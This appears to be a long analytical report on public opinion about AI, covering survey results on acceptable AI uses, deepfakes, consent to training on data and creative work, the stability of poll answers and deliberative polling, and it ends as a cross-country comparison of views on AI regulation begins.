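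Some people refuse to put a price on their privacy. A user who believes that a company has no business training on private conversations may refuse to pay the company to stop, just as a tenant might refuse to pay a landlord not to read her mail. Researchers running a choice experiment can count this refusal as indifference, or drop the user's answers if they reject every plan. Experiments on selling data give a rough idea of how common outright refusal is. In Berke and colleagues' study, about 5% of participants said they would not share their purchase data for any amount, and 47% said Amazon should not be able to sell it, even though another answer option offered them part of the profit.

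Prices also reflect what people can afford. Lin and Strulov-Shlain found that poorer, younger and less educated people asked for less money for their Facebook data, and that the design of the form influenced them more. If privacy went to whoever would pay the most for it, these groups would probably get less of it, however much it mattered to them. Part of this already happens with ChatGPT, since OpenAI gives business customers an opt-in rule but leaves individual users to opt out.

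## Which uses of AI models do people accept?

Few people accept uses of AI that expose or sexualise someone who hasn't agreed, or that leave an important decision about a person entirely to a machine. People disagree much more about AI that advises its own user. Some also use AI for things they don't say it should be allowed to do.

From 1 to 5 April 2026, YouGov asked 1,082 US adult citizens whether publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do various things. Each person saw ten of the 15 uses, chosen at random, so about 720 people judged each one. The margin of error for each use is nearly 5 points, allowing for weighting. The table shows 11 of the 15 results and leaves out the few people who preferred not to say.

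| What the AI tool would do | Should be allowed | Should not be allowed | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make sexually explicit content of real adults without their consent | 4% | 88% | 8% |
| Explain how to make illegal drugs | 4% | 86% | 8% |
| Identify private individuals in images without their consent | 7% | 77% | 14% |
| Explain how to make weapons | 7% | 76% | 13% |
| Make "undressed" images of real adults, such as in underwear | 11% | 76% | 12% |
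| Recommend how people should vote | 8% | 73% | 17% |
| Give definitive diagnoses or treatment plans | 18% | 59% | 20% |
| Make realistic images of public figures | 21% | 59% | 17% |
| Give medical information without a definitive diagnosis or treatment plan | 27% | 54% | 17% |
| Give personalised legal advice | 27% | 45% | 26% |
| Offer advice on investments and finance | 39% | 34% | 25% |

Most of the uses that at least three-quarters of people reject could hurt someone other than the user. For example, when a user asks a model to identify a stranger from a photo, the stranger bears the risk and has no chance to refuse. By contrast, a user who asks about a pension fund is mainly risking their own money.

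That difference doesn't explain every result. Instructions for self-harm endanger the user, and 86% would forbid them, so the severity of the harm and the user's vulnerability probably matter too. Voters can ignore a chatbot's recommendation, but 73% of respondents would forbid it from making one. They may worry that a company could sway an election by giving millions of people the same advice.

It is also hard to tell how much of the opposition depends on consent. The question about sexually explicit content mentioned that the adults had not consented, but the question about "undressed" images didn't mention consent. The 12-point difference in opposition could come from that omission or from the "undressed" images being milder.

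### Risk and personal advice

Whether people accept a use of AI depends on more than how risky they think it is. For *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) recruited 589 Americans through Prolific, matched to the population on sex, age and politics. Each person judged 12 uses from a list of 100. They first ticked whether each use was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or likely to reduce accountability, and then rated it from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

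People gave relying on AI to manage personal finances an average rating of 4.25, just above neutral, although 79% called it risky. Relying on AI to decide how to vote averaged only 2.11, even though fewer people (67%) called it risky. But 34% thought it dishonest and 41% unnatural, compared with 1% and 7% for managing finances. Only about 70 people rated each use, but these differences are too large to attribute to chance.

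In YouGov's April survey, 30% of adults had got health advice from an AI tool and another 22% would consider it, but only 27% thought AI tools should be allowed to give medical information. So at least a quarter had used AI for health advice, or were open to it, without saying that AI should be allowed to give medical information. Some may trust themselves to spot a bad answer but worry about other people. Others may have misread a long question, since opposition to AI giving medical information was only 5 points lower than opposition to it giving definitive diagnoses. If a developer stopped its AI from answering medical questions because of this poll, many people would lose a source of health advice they use.

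People with higher incomes are much more willing to let AI give financial and legal advice. *Acceptability of AI Uses* (YouGov, 2026) put the same 15 questions to 1,133 US adults in January. Among people with family incomes of at least $100,000, 59% would allow AI to offer investment advice, compared with 33% of those with under $50,000. For legal advice, the figures were 40% and 22%. People who can't afford a lawyer may be less able to recover from a mistake, even though they might seem to have the most to gain from a free alternative. Party made little difference to views on AI legal advice, which 52% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans opposed.

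### Decisions about other people

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University surveyed 2,122 US adults, and more than 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). Support crossed party lines and extended to people with the most positive views of AI. The researchers were surprised that daily users wanted the right too.

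Such a right resembles an opt-out rule, because an AI can handle the case unless the person objects. A patient could support the right and still be happy for a chatbot to renew her prescriptions. She might also be less keen to ask for a human if that meant waiting three months. The 73% is therefore better evidence that people want the choice than that they would often ask for a human.

Many Americans would keep AI out of some decisions completely. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults, who were online volunteers whose answers were weighted to match the population. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide on its own who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% said AI shouldn't be used at all. For hiring, 34% would let AI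 assist but not make the final decision, compared with 26% for parole.

Respondents agreed more widely on disclosure. About three-quarters wanted employers, companies and schools to say when they use AI to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Many of those three-quarters must reject AI in such decisions altogether, so telling job applicants about an AI screening system would not necessarily make it acceptable to them.

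### Sexual deepfakes

Using someone's face, body or voice is a special case because the person whose consent matters usually isn't the user. A chatbot company can ask its customers to accept its terms, but a customer can't consent on behalf of a woman whose photo they upload.

This happened on a large scale with Grok, the AI tool made by Elon Musk's company xAI, when users had it "undress" photos of women and, in some reported cases, apparent children. During the controversy, 87% of Britons said AI companies should not be allowed to generate such images of adults, and 96% said the same about children (YouGov's *AI tools should not be allowed to make undressed images say Britons*). In the American poll that January, 86% of women and 73% of men were against "undressed" images of adults.

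A survey of 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, by the research firm Crest Advisory, seems to show much more tolerance. NPCC's *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025), a press release from British police chiefs, states that one in four people saw nothing wrong with creating and sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, or felt neutral about it.

The one-in-four figure combines approval with neutrality, so it doesn't estimate how many people approve. According to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes*, the questions covered viewing, sharing, creating and selling the images, and both legality and morality. Someone unsure whether viewing is illegal could have chosen a neutral answer while finding it repugnant. The police called the survey nationally representative,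 but Crest Advisory told the regulator Ofcom that the study's design made it inappropriate to generalise the results to the wider population.

People may also picture different things when asked about "deepfakes". In the Crest survey, 43% of people who had seen one, or thought they might have, described the content as humorous. The participants in *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) rarely saw deepfakes as entertainment, and described them as dangerous and easy to use as weapons. Someone thinking of a political parody could therefore answer a general question about deepfakes differently from someone thinking of blackmail.

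*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) summarises an American survey from 2024 in which participants strongly opposed making and sharing intimate AI images without consent, especially images of sexual acts. Their views varied with their gender, their attitudes to sexual consent, and the relationship between the creator and the person shown.

### Voices and actors

YouGov's April survey also covered AI in filmmaking, including several uses of voices and faces. About 720 people judged each use.

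| What filmmakers would use AI for | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubbing a film into other languages | 55% | 28% | 16% |
| Narrating by voiceover | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| Making dialogue in a language the actors don't speak | 45% | 36% | 19% |
| Making an actor look younger | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| Playing a role that a human would normally play | 22% | 62% | 16% |
| Re-creating dead actors | 20% | 55% | 25% |

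People were more willing to accept artificial voices than re-created actors, but YouGov didn't mention copying a particular person's voice in any of its questions. A studio could dub a film with a clone of the star's voice or with a synthetic voice that belongs to nobody. YouGov also didn't specify whether the actor had agreed or been paid. For both reasons, the answers are poor evidence of what people think about voice cloning. YouGov's published results don't cover imitation of an artist's style.

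Consent might explain why more people accepted making an actor look younger than re-creating a dead one, since a living actor can agree to the change and negotiate a fee. But 62% objected to an AI character taking a human role, which needn't involve anyone's likeness. Some people in that group, and some of the 55% who objected to re-creating dead actors, may have wanted to protect living actors' jobs. Those people would have objected to re-creating a dead actor even if the actor had signed a contract. A vignette experiment that varied consent and payment but kept the role the same could separate these concerns.

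### Simulations of the dead

Companies also sell chatbots that imitate dead relatives, often called griefbots or deadbots. EU data protection law does not cover the data of dead people. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) describes a proposal by the ethicists Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska that a deadbot should require explicit consent from the person it imitates, given while they were alive, or at least permission from the next of kin. The survivor would also have to agree to use it.

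The person's own consent doesn't seem to be enough for most people. Eriksson and colleagues asked about creating an AI version of yourself to interact with others after your death, which implies that the dead person chose it, but the average rating was only 2.42 out of 7. While 92% ticked "unnatural", only 30% ticked "risky" and 30% "dishonest". 20% thought it would benefit anyone.

Mourners may see more benefit in the idea than people only imagining it. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026) cites survey research in which the main reasons for accepting such systems were emotional support, relief from negative feelings and escapism. Older people were more likely to resist them on ethical grounds. A low rating doesn't mean people want a ban, because someone can find a practice unnatural and still think a widow should be free to choose it.

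### Predicting what people will accept

Eriksson and colleagues used the five qualities on their list to predict how acceptable people would find each use. For uses by organisations, their equation for the average rating was:

Acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × Risky + 1.05 × Beneficial − 2.27 × Dishonest − 2.62 × Unnatural − 0.99 × Reduces accountability

The equation uses the share of participants who ticked each quality. For AI that makes hiring decisions without human review, the shares were 0.64 for risky, 0.45 for beneficial, 0.27 for dishonest, 0.51 for unnatural and 0.68 for reducing accountability. With these values, the equation gives 2.72, and the actual average was 2.73.

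When the researchers predicted the average rating of each of the 100 uses from the other 99, the five qualities accounted for 91.4% of the variation. Risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6%, so weighing harms against benefits explains much of it but misses something important. Benefit mattered most for personal uses. Among organisational uses, its effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, while reduced accountability clearly lowered acceptance.

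The 91.4% figure overstates how well the qualities explain people's judgments. Participants ticked the qualities just before rating the same uses, so someone who already disliked a use may have ticked several faults to match. When Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted and rejected each use, the qualities accounted for only 46.6% of the variation. "Unnatural" may also be little more than another way to express disapproval. The model also predicts the average rating of each use, but differences between uses accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings. Much of the rest came from people disagreeing about the same use.

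### The reasons people give

In *Why (Not) Use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) recruited 197 people through Prolific, with quotas for ethnicity and age, and asked them to explain their judgments of AI systems in their own words. Of these, 100 judged five systems that would do a human's job, and 97 judged five for personal health. For each system, participants answered yes or no to whether developers should build it and whether they themselves would use it. They also gave a reason and described what would change their mind about building it. The percentages below are calculated from the average scores that Mun and colleagues report.

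| AI system | Should be developed | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition planner | 93% | 85% |
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
| Medical adviser | 67% | 62% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
| Interviewer for government benefits | 58% | 61% |
| Lawyer | 52% | 56% |
| Primary school teacher | 38% | 43% |

Support for an AI lawyer looks much higher in Mun and colleagues' study than in YouGov's polls, but the study had a small sample of paid volunteers and offered no "don't know" option. A quarter of YouGov's respondents chose "don't know" for legal advice.

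Most people gave reasons about consequences, such as saving time or giving more people access to medical advice. Such reasons appeared in over 90% of the explanations for the nutrition planner and the IT specialist, two of the most popular systems. Other people thought using AI for the task was wrong or unsuitable in itself. One participant wrote, "Human interaction is better". Mun and colleagues call this rule-based reasoning, and it was most common for the AI teacher (30%) and AI lawyer (22%).

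When people gave a rule-based reason, they were 23 percentage points less likely to support development, after adjusting for other features of their answers. The rule may not have caused the opposition, since people often decide first and look for a justification afterwards. The researchers also used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the answers. It agreed well with human judges on the type of reasoning, but less well on some other categories.

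Concern for people's wellbeing was the most common moral theme, appearing in 48% of explanations. It led one participant to support the AI teacher because it could reach children confined to bed, and led others to oppose it because they thought children need human contact to learn. Fairness came up in 66% of explanations about the benefits interviewer, partly because some people hoped an AI would be less biased than an official. Who benefits also mattered to people. One participant would turn against the AI teacher if schools used it to replace teachers and save money.

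None of the ten systems copied anyone's face or voice, so participants had little reason to mention rights over their own data or likeness. The study is good evidence that people often reason about harm and benefit when they judge AI services, but it can't show how they reason about deepfakes.

In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, MIT professor Jackson Lu and colleagues offer a simpler account, that people favour AI only when it seems more capable than a human and the task doesn't seem to need personal treatment. This fits the difference between IT support and teaching, but not the popularity of the nutrition planner, which gives personalised advice. The theory is about when people prefer AI to a human, though, and someone can want a nutrition planner to exist without preferring it to a dietitian.

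Many of the judgments in Mun's study were conditional. Only about 7% of answers gave no circumstance that would change the person's mind, though the question prompted people to name one, so some may have invented it. One participant would accept the AI benefits interviewer if it only read and screened applications and left the decision to a human. Another would reject the AI lawyer if it put too many human lawyers out of work. A yes-or-no poll would count the first person as an opponent and the second as a supporter, even if a developer could reverse both answers by changing how it deployed the system.

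## How stable are the answers?

Overall opinion on AI usually changes slowly when pollsters repeat the same question. But the size of a majority, and sometimes which side has it, depends heavily on the wording and on who answers. It is much less clear whether individuals' views are stable, because researchers have rarely asked the same people the same question about training data twice.

### One British dispute, several majorities

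In Britain, both sides of the argument over copyright and AI can point to a poll in their favour. Cambridge University Press commissioned the YouGov poll that found most people in favour of making AI companies pay, and announced the result in *Public back firms paying for content to train AI models* no later than August 2025. In February 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, published *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training*. It reported a Freshwater Strategy poll that found more support than opposition for letting AI models learn from online content.

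The government's consultation produced a bigger majority than either poll, and that majority favoured requiring licences in all cases. YouGov has also run polls with no named sponsor that asked the British public about AI training, in 2024 (*Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to 'scrape' content*) and again in 2026.

The table shows the questions side by side. The quoted words are exact for the consultation and the scraping question, but come from published summaries for the two sponsored polls.

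| Source | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InPublishing, on the Cambridge poll | 2,221 UK adults | Whether to make companies pay "for what they have used from content creators" | 67% for, 9% against |
| CCIA | British voters | Whether to let AI models "learn from publicly available online content" | Support 14 points ahead of opposition |
| UK Intellectual Property Office's *Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* | Anyone who chose to respond | "Which option do you prefer and why?" | 88% licences in all cases, 7% no change, 3% opt-out, 0.5% free use (online responses) |
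| YouGov | 5,406 British adults in 2024 and 9,816 in 2026 | When AI companies should be "allowed to 'scrape' content" belonging to publishers and artists | Most common answer 44% both times |

Only the two YouGov scraping polls can be compared directly, because they asked the same question of the same population. The Cambridge and CCIA polls covered similar populations but asked about different things. The consultation can't be compared with any of the polls, since its respondents selected themselves.

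The Cambridge and CCIA results are compatible. Someone who thinks AI models should be allowed to learn from public web pages, and that AI companies should pay the people who wrote those pages, would say yes to both polls. India's proposed licence would work this way. The polls would conflict only if one had asked about training without payment or about a right to refuse.

Their wording also brings different things to mind. "Pay for what they have used" sounds like settling a bill, while "learn" suggests what people do at school. YouGov's question used "scrape" and said the models would learn to create similar content, which may have made respondents think of competition with artists. Each description is defensible, and pollsters have no neutral term to use instead.

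CCIA also reports that most voters would find it concerning if the UK regulated AI more than other countries, "potentially slowing innovation" and driving companies and investment away. If respondents saw that warning in the question, they were partly reacting to the harm it described. A question that described stricter rules as protecting British authors might have found majority support for them.

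Both polls came from organisations with a stake in the result. Mandy Hill, the managing director of Cambridge University Press, is also president of the Publishers Association. Two months before the CCIA poll, Freshwater Strategy's UK manager co-published the firm's policy brief *UK AI at risk* (2025), which argued that outdated copyright laws threatened Britain's AI ambitions. This doesn't mean that anyone tampered with the answers, but a sponsor can get a helpful result honestly by choosing which question to ask.

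### What CCIA's average hides

CCIA gives its main result as a net figure, the share in favour minus the share against. A net result of +14 could mean 57% in favour and 43% against, or 30% in favour and 16% against with more than half undecided. The Cambridge result is +58 on the same measure.

Among people who use AI assistants, CCIA's figure was +37. These users made up 68% of voters, so it is possible to work out the figure for everyone else:

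0.68 × 37 + 0.32 × N = 14, so N ≈ −35

Among voters who don't use AI assistants, opposition to training on online content exceeded support by about 35 points. CCIA's headline that British voters back reform is true on average, but not for these voters, who make up a third of the electorate.

CCIA expects support to grow as more people use AI. That would follow if using AI made people more favourable to training, but it is at least as likely that people who already liked AI took it up first. If the third of people who don't use chatbots started using them without changing their minds, the overall figure would stay at +14 and the figure for users would fall to +14.

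### How the consultation got its 88%

The consultation's figures changed between two government documents because the government changed which responses it counted. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) put support for licences in all cases at 88%, counting only the preferences people gave on the online form. For its full report in March 2026, the government tried to count emailed preferences as well. Support for licences in all cases fell to 81%, and support for leaving the law alone rose from 7% to 10%.

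If both percentages are shares of all the responses counted, the emails must have been very different from the online forms:

0.81 × 11,520 − 0.88 × 10,110 ≈ 434 emails for licences in all cases

That is about 31% of the 1,410 emails, and the same calculation gives about 31% for no change. Rounding makes both figures uncertain by several points, but both are far below 88%.

The most likely reason is that the two options were hard to tell apart. The government points out that copyright law would stay largely as it is under the licensing option. Many supporters of that option were happy with the existing law and wanted better enforcement, mainly by making developers disclose what they had trained on. These people could tick a box for stronger copyright if they responded online, but if they emailed, they wrote in their own words and an official had to decide which option they meant.

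Paul Fleming, general secretary of the performers' union Equity, avoided this problem by adding the two options together. He told Broadcast that 95% backed strengthening or maintaining copyright (*Almost nine in 10 respondents advocate for rights protections on tech*). This figure is a more robust description of the online responses than the 88%, because it doesn't depend on how people read the labels.

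Campaigners' template letters were not the main cause of the result. Just under a third of responses used one, and even if all of those had come through the online form and supported licensing, support would still be above 80% without them. The wording of the form didn't favour licensing either. One question asked whether respondents agreed that the opt-out plan was the most likely to meet the government's objectives, and people tend to agree somewhat more when a question asks for agreement, which would have favoured the opt-out plan.

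A different option would have won if more people from the technology sector and fewer from the creative industries had responded. The government attributed the results partly to the large response from individual creators and the creative industries, most of whom opposed its plan. Most respondents from the technology sector preferred either the opt-out plan or a broader exception with no opt-out.

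On the other side, CCIA's *UK AI Ecosystem Poll Shows The Importance Of Copyright And AI Regulation* (2025) reported that 99% of 500 developers, investors and others in the British AI sector said AI development relies on mining publicly available data. Neither the 88% nor the 99% measures public opinion, but TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* presented the consultation's 3% as the share of "the public" who agreed with ministers.

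### The same question at a later date

YouGov's scraping question is the best evidence of how British opinion on training has changed. YouGov first asked it on 18 October 2024, two months before the consultation opened, and repeated it on 7 March 2026, eleven days before the government published its report. In between, copyright and AI became a major subject of debate in Parliament, and creative industry groups campaigned hard.

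The most common of the five answers got 44% in both polls, and none of the others moved by more than four points. This comparison assumes that YouGov listed the answers in the same order both times. A four-point change is larger than sampling error should produce in samples this large, so the answers did shift somewhat. But each poll took place on a single day, and people who respond on a Friday in October may differ slightly from those who respond on a Saturday in March.

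Steady totals can hide a lot of individual change. If a tenth of the population switched from yes to no and another tenth from no to yes, the totals would stay the same. A pollster has to survey the same people again to detect those changes.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania did this with questions on AI. It surveyed 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026 and interviewed 1,241 of them again in June and July. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives both sets of results. The last column of the table shows how closely people's two answers matched. A score of 1 means everyone kept the same position relative to others, and 0 means the first answer did not help predict the second.

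| Question | Feb–Mar | Jun–Jul | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard at least a moderate amount about AI | 78% | 76% | 0.56 |
| Had not used AI in the past month | 16% | 21% | 0.66 |
| Expected AI to have a negative impact on the US over ten years | 42% | 39% | 0.64 |
| Expected it to have a positive impact | 17% | 18% | 0.64 |
| Thought the government had done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | Not reported |
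| Opposed new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% | 0.55 |

The survey repeated no questions about training data, so it can show only how steady views on AI are in general. The national totals for AI's expected impact and for regulation hardly changed. The correlation of 0.64 for expected impact is moderate, so a fair number of people gave noticeably different answers four months apart. That correlation also leaves out about 12% of the people interviewed twice, most or all of whom were unsure at least once. Including them would probably make opinion look less steady.

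Views on data centres did change. Opposition rose by 11.8 points between the two surveys, and by 12.5 points when Annenberg looked only at people who took part in both. The second estimate is more precise (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1 points, compared with 6.9 to 16.6) because it removes differences between the samples. Opposition rose among both Democrats (57% to 69%) and Republicans (39% to 54%), and the share who were strongly opposed rose from 31% to 44%. Random answers push the total in both directions, so they couldn't have caused this rise.

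The other low correlation, 0.56, was between people's reports in March and July of how much they had heard about AI, although the total barely changed. Few people can have heard a great deal about AI by March and only a little by July. More likely, people had trouble choosing between "a lot" and "a moderate amount" and answered differently each time. The same difficulty must explain some of the inconsistency in answers to opinion questions.

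Even answers about behaviour can change unexpectedly. The share of people who had used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, while other surveys show more people using it. Students and teachers were on holiday for much of the second survey, which may account for part of the drop.

### Changing from day to day

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. Many of the teams found that public opinion changed often, "even day-to-day", according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). OpenAI concluded that developers should look for deeper values that are hard to change and consult people often enough to notice when views shift.

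OpenAI gives no figures for the changes, and sampling is a simpler explanation for at least some of them. If a team recruits 100 new people each day from an evenly split population whose views never change, two days' results can easily differ by up to 14 points by chance. The mix of recruits can also vary. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of what AI models did, so recruiting a few more optimists one day than the day before would look like a change in public opinion.

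Given the YouGov and Annenberg results, real daily swings in overall public opinion seem unlikely. Individuals may well answer differently from one day to the next, but researchers would need to survey the same people on both days to show it.

The participants seem to have expected change. In one project, an average of 85% of participants supported a clause proposing that the rules for AI be updated regularly as new issues arise and understanding improves.

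### What happens when people discuss it

An opinion may be stable simply because nobody has challenged it. A deliberative poll tests this by asking panel members the same questions before and after their discussions. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s, and *DeliberationBench* (2026) summarises what such polls tend to find.

Average opinion often changes substantially, and participants usually know more at the end. The political sides can also move closer together on complicated policy questions, but this is less likely when people's positions are mainly an expression of identity. Training AI on the open internet looks like a complicated policy question, since YouGov's 2024 American poll found Democrats and Republicans nearly equally opposed to it.

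Opinion may change during a deliberation for reasons unrelated to it. A control group, which answers both surveys but takes no part in the discussion, allows for this:

Effect of deliberation = change among participants − change among controls

In Annenberg's survey, opposition to new data centres rose by 12 points over four months without any discussions. Suppose it rose by 15 points over the same period among people who took part in discussions. The discussions' true effect would be about 3 points, but without a control group the organisers might credit them with all 15.

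The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, often working with Meta, has run most of the large deliberative polls on AI. For a 2023 forum on chatbots, the lab recruited 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 more people as controls (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024)). Participants met by video in 166 groups of about ten, on a platform that used AI to help moderate. They discussed questions such as which human traits chatbots should never have and how much unpredictability is too much.

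Afterwards they were more positive about AI's impact, according to Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the lab. The change was especially noticeable among people who had known little about AI. The attitudes of AI users and non-users also moved closer together, which suggests that discussion might narrow the gap between the two groups in CCIA's poll.

The control groups make it unlikely that news events caused these changes, but they can't show which part of the weekend did. Participants read briefing papers, talked to strangers, heard from experts and spent hours on a platform run partly by AI. Any of these could have made them more positive about AI. Giving groups different briefing papers, or having the controls meet to discuss something else, would help identify the cause.

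A later forum came closer to consent. Nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey considered how far AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) should act on their own initiative, and what trade-offs this involves for consent and transparency. Another 1,033 people served as controls (Stanford CDDRL's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025)). The consent at issue was to what an assistant does on someone's behalf, such as sending a message, and people could hold quite different views on consent to training.

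The lab has since held forums on other AI topics:

- In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on automated decisions (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*).
- In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents, in a forum that Meta held with Microsoft, PayPal and other companies (Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*).
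- For a June 2026 report, 319 Americans discussed wearable AI devices (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026)).

The Colorado group is too small to estimate opinion across the state precisely. A random sample of 52 has a margin of error of nearly 14 points. The group is better suited to measuring whether these 52 people changed their minds, since comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation.

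*Beyond Polarization* (2026) linked opinion change in deliberation to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments, although the results varied with how argument quality was measured. If this also holds for deliberation about AI, people's views afterwards are better informed than their first answers and don't merely reflect group pressure.

Evidence from one of the projects OpenAI describes is weaker. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) reports answers to questions asked before and after a series of online dialogues. Each time, more people thought after taking part that the public had useful insights into how AI assistants should answer difficult questions. In a later dialogue, support for a proposed policy rose every time after participants had evaluated its clauses one by one.

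The report on these dialogues mentions no control group. Participants had just spent time offering their insights, which gave them an obvious reason to think the public has insights to offer. Reading a policy closely may also have reassured them, or they may have felt they should support the whole policy after approving most of its parts. Asking them again a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

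### Invented answers

Some survey answers may not express any opinion that existed before the question. The political scientist Philip Converse made the classic case for this in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using survey interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's answers matched about as poorly over two years as over four, whereas if they had been gradually changing their minds, the answers should have matched less well over the longer period.

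Converse concluded that a minority held firm views that never changed, while everyone else answered as if at random. He called these made-up answers "non-attitudes". On this account, people give them because an interviewer has asked and they would feel rude or ignorant having nothing to say.

Under the theory, if a share *s* of people have settled views and the rest answer at random with a similar spread, the correlation between any two surveys is about *s*. Annenberg's correlation of 0.64 would then mean that about 64% of Americans who gave an answer had a settled view of AI's impact and the other 36% were guessing.

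Christopher Achen, another political scientist, argued in 1975 that the fault lay mostly with the questions. Perhaps nearly everyone has a real view, but the wording is vague and the answer options don't quite fit, so each answer is the person's view plus some error. This can also produce a correlation of 0.64 without anyone guessing. A third possibility is that people answer accurately but some of them change their minds between surveys, which can produce the same correlation.

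A third interview helps to separate real change from noise. Under standard assumptions, the reliability of a question (the share of the variation in answers that isn't noise) is:

Reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second surveys, and the other subscripts work the same way. Suppose a third Annenberg survey found a correlation of 0.64 with the second, the same as between the first two. If the first and third also correlated at 0.64, reliability would be 0.64 and all the inconsistency would be noise. If they correlated at only 0.41, reliability would be 1 and all the inconsistency would come from people changing their minds.

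Surveying the same people three times can also help to decide between Converse's and Achen's models. In Converse's model, everyone who changes their answer between the first and second surveys is guessing, so their second answer doesn't help predict their third. In Achen's model, these people still have a view, so their second answer should predict their third to some degree.

### Settled values under different wordings

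Another explanation, which John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992, is that most people hold several relevant ideas, some of them in conflict, and answer from whichever come to mind first. A photographer may believe both that artists deserve to be paid and that anyone should be free to learn from what is on the internet. Cambridge's question would remind her of the first belief and CCIA's of the second. Her answers would look inconsistent, but both would reflect beliefs she already held.

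Wording effects therefore don't always prove that people have no opinion. The table shows what would help distinguish an invented answer from a settled value that people express differently depending on the wording.

| Test | Invented answer | Settled value |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same people the same question a month later | Many switch, in both directions | Most give the same answer |
| Offer "no opinion" as a respectable choice | Many take it | Few take it |
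| State exactly who pays and who can refuse | The original wording still affects the answer | The effect of the wording mostly disappears |
| Ask about related cases | One answer says little about the next | The answers follow a pattern |
| Give new facts | The answer follows the latest argument | The answer changes if the facts bear on the value |

The third test is the most useful one for the British dispute. A pollster could give half of a sample the Cambridge wording and half the CCIA wording, then ask everyone about the same detailed scheme, in which companies may train on any public web page but must pay a fee, and authors can't refuse. Whichever wording they saw first, people who care mainly about payment should accept the scheme and people who care mainly about control should reject it. If those who saw "learn" still gave much more favourable answers than those who saw "pay", the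 first wording would be shaping answers that a settled value should determine. Repeating the poll with the same people a month later, with the wordings swapped, would also cover the first test.

The last test requires researchers to separate what people believe from what they want. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) offers a good model in two of its survey questions. One asks whether human doctors will still be better than AI at managing medical treatment in 10 to 20 years, and the other asks whether the respondent would still want a human doctor. Someone who thinks AI will be better but would still choose a human has a value that evidence about accuracy shouldn't shift. If a person's preference changes with the facts, they may also have a settled value, which is to have whichever doctor, human or AI, gets the best results.

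A survey about training data might similarly ask people whether a model stores copies of family photographs, and whether a company should need permission to train on them. If people still wanted companies to ask permission after learning how training works, their view wouldn't depend on a misunderstanding.

Existing polls partly pass some of these tests. In the Cambridge poll, about a quarter of respondents took neither side, so people without an opinion didn't all feel forced to give one. People answering at random would split evenly between the two sides, so they could account for at most the 9% of the sample who opposed payment and an equal number of those in favour. That leaves at least 58% of the sample leaning towards payment for some common reason. By the same reasoning, the minimum leaning towards allowing training in CCIA's poll is only 14%.

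The wording of the question could still explain why so many people agree. The answers of people who choose at random, as Converse described, tend to cancel out, but people who invent an answer by following cues in the question all move in the same direction. The price range on a form had a similar effect on people's valuations of their Facebook data. A large majority in one poll is therefore weaker evidence of a settled value than smaller majorities in several polls with different wordings.

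By that standard, the objection to companies taking data or creative work without asking or paying is probably real for most people. It appears in several countries, in surveys with different wordings and sponsors, and in questions about both privacy and copyright. Views on particular schemes are probably less stable, because few people can have had an opinion on capped fees or extended collective licensing before a researcher described them, and their answers will depend a good deal on the description.

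## How much do views differ between countries?

In recent surveys, people in most countries want AI rules to put safety before innovation, but this preference is much stronger in some countries than in others. Views differ more on who should make the rules. Most of this evidence concerns general attitudes, such as worry, trust and support for regulation. It doesn't show whether people in one country are more willing than people in another to let companies train AI on their data.

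### An experiment in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a choice experiment on AI regulation with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. The survey company Dynata recruited about 2,000 people in each country from its online panels in December 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education.

Each participant saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals had three features:

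- the aim (people's safety against AI harms, or technological innovation)
- who would develop the rules (government authorities or technology firms)
- the level at which they would apply (national or international)

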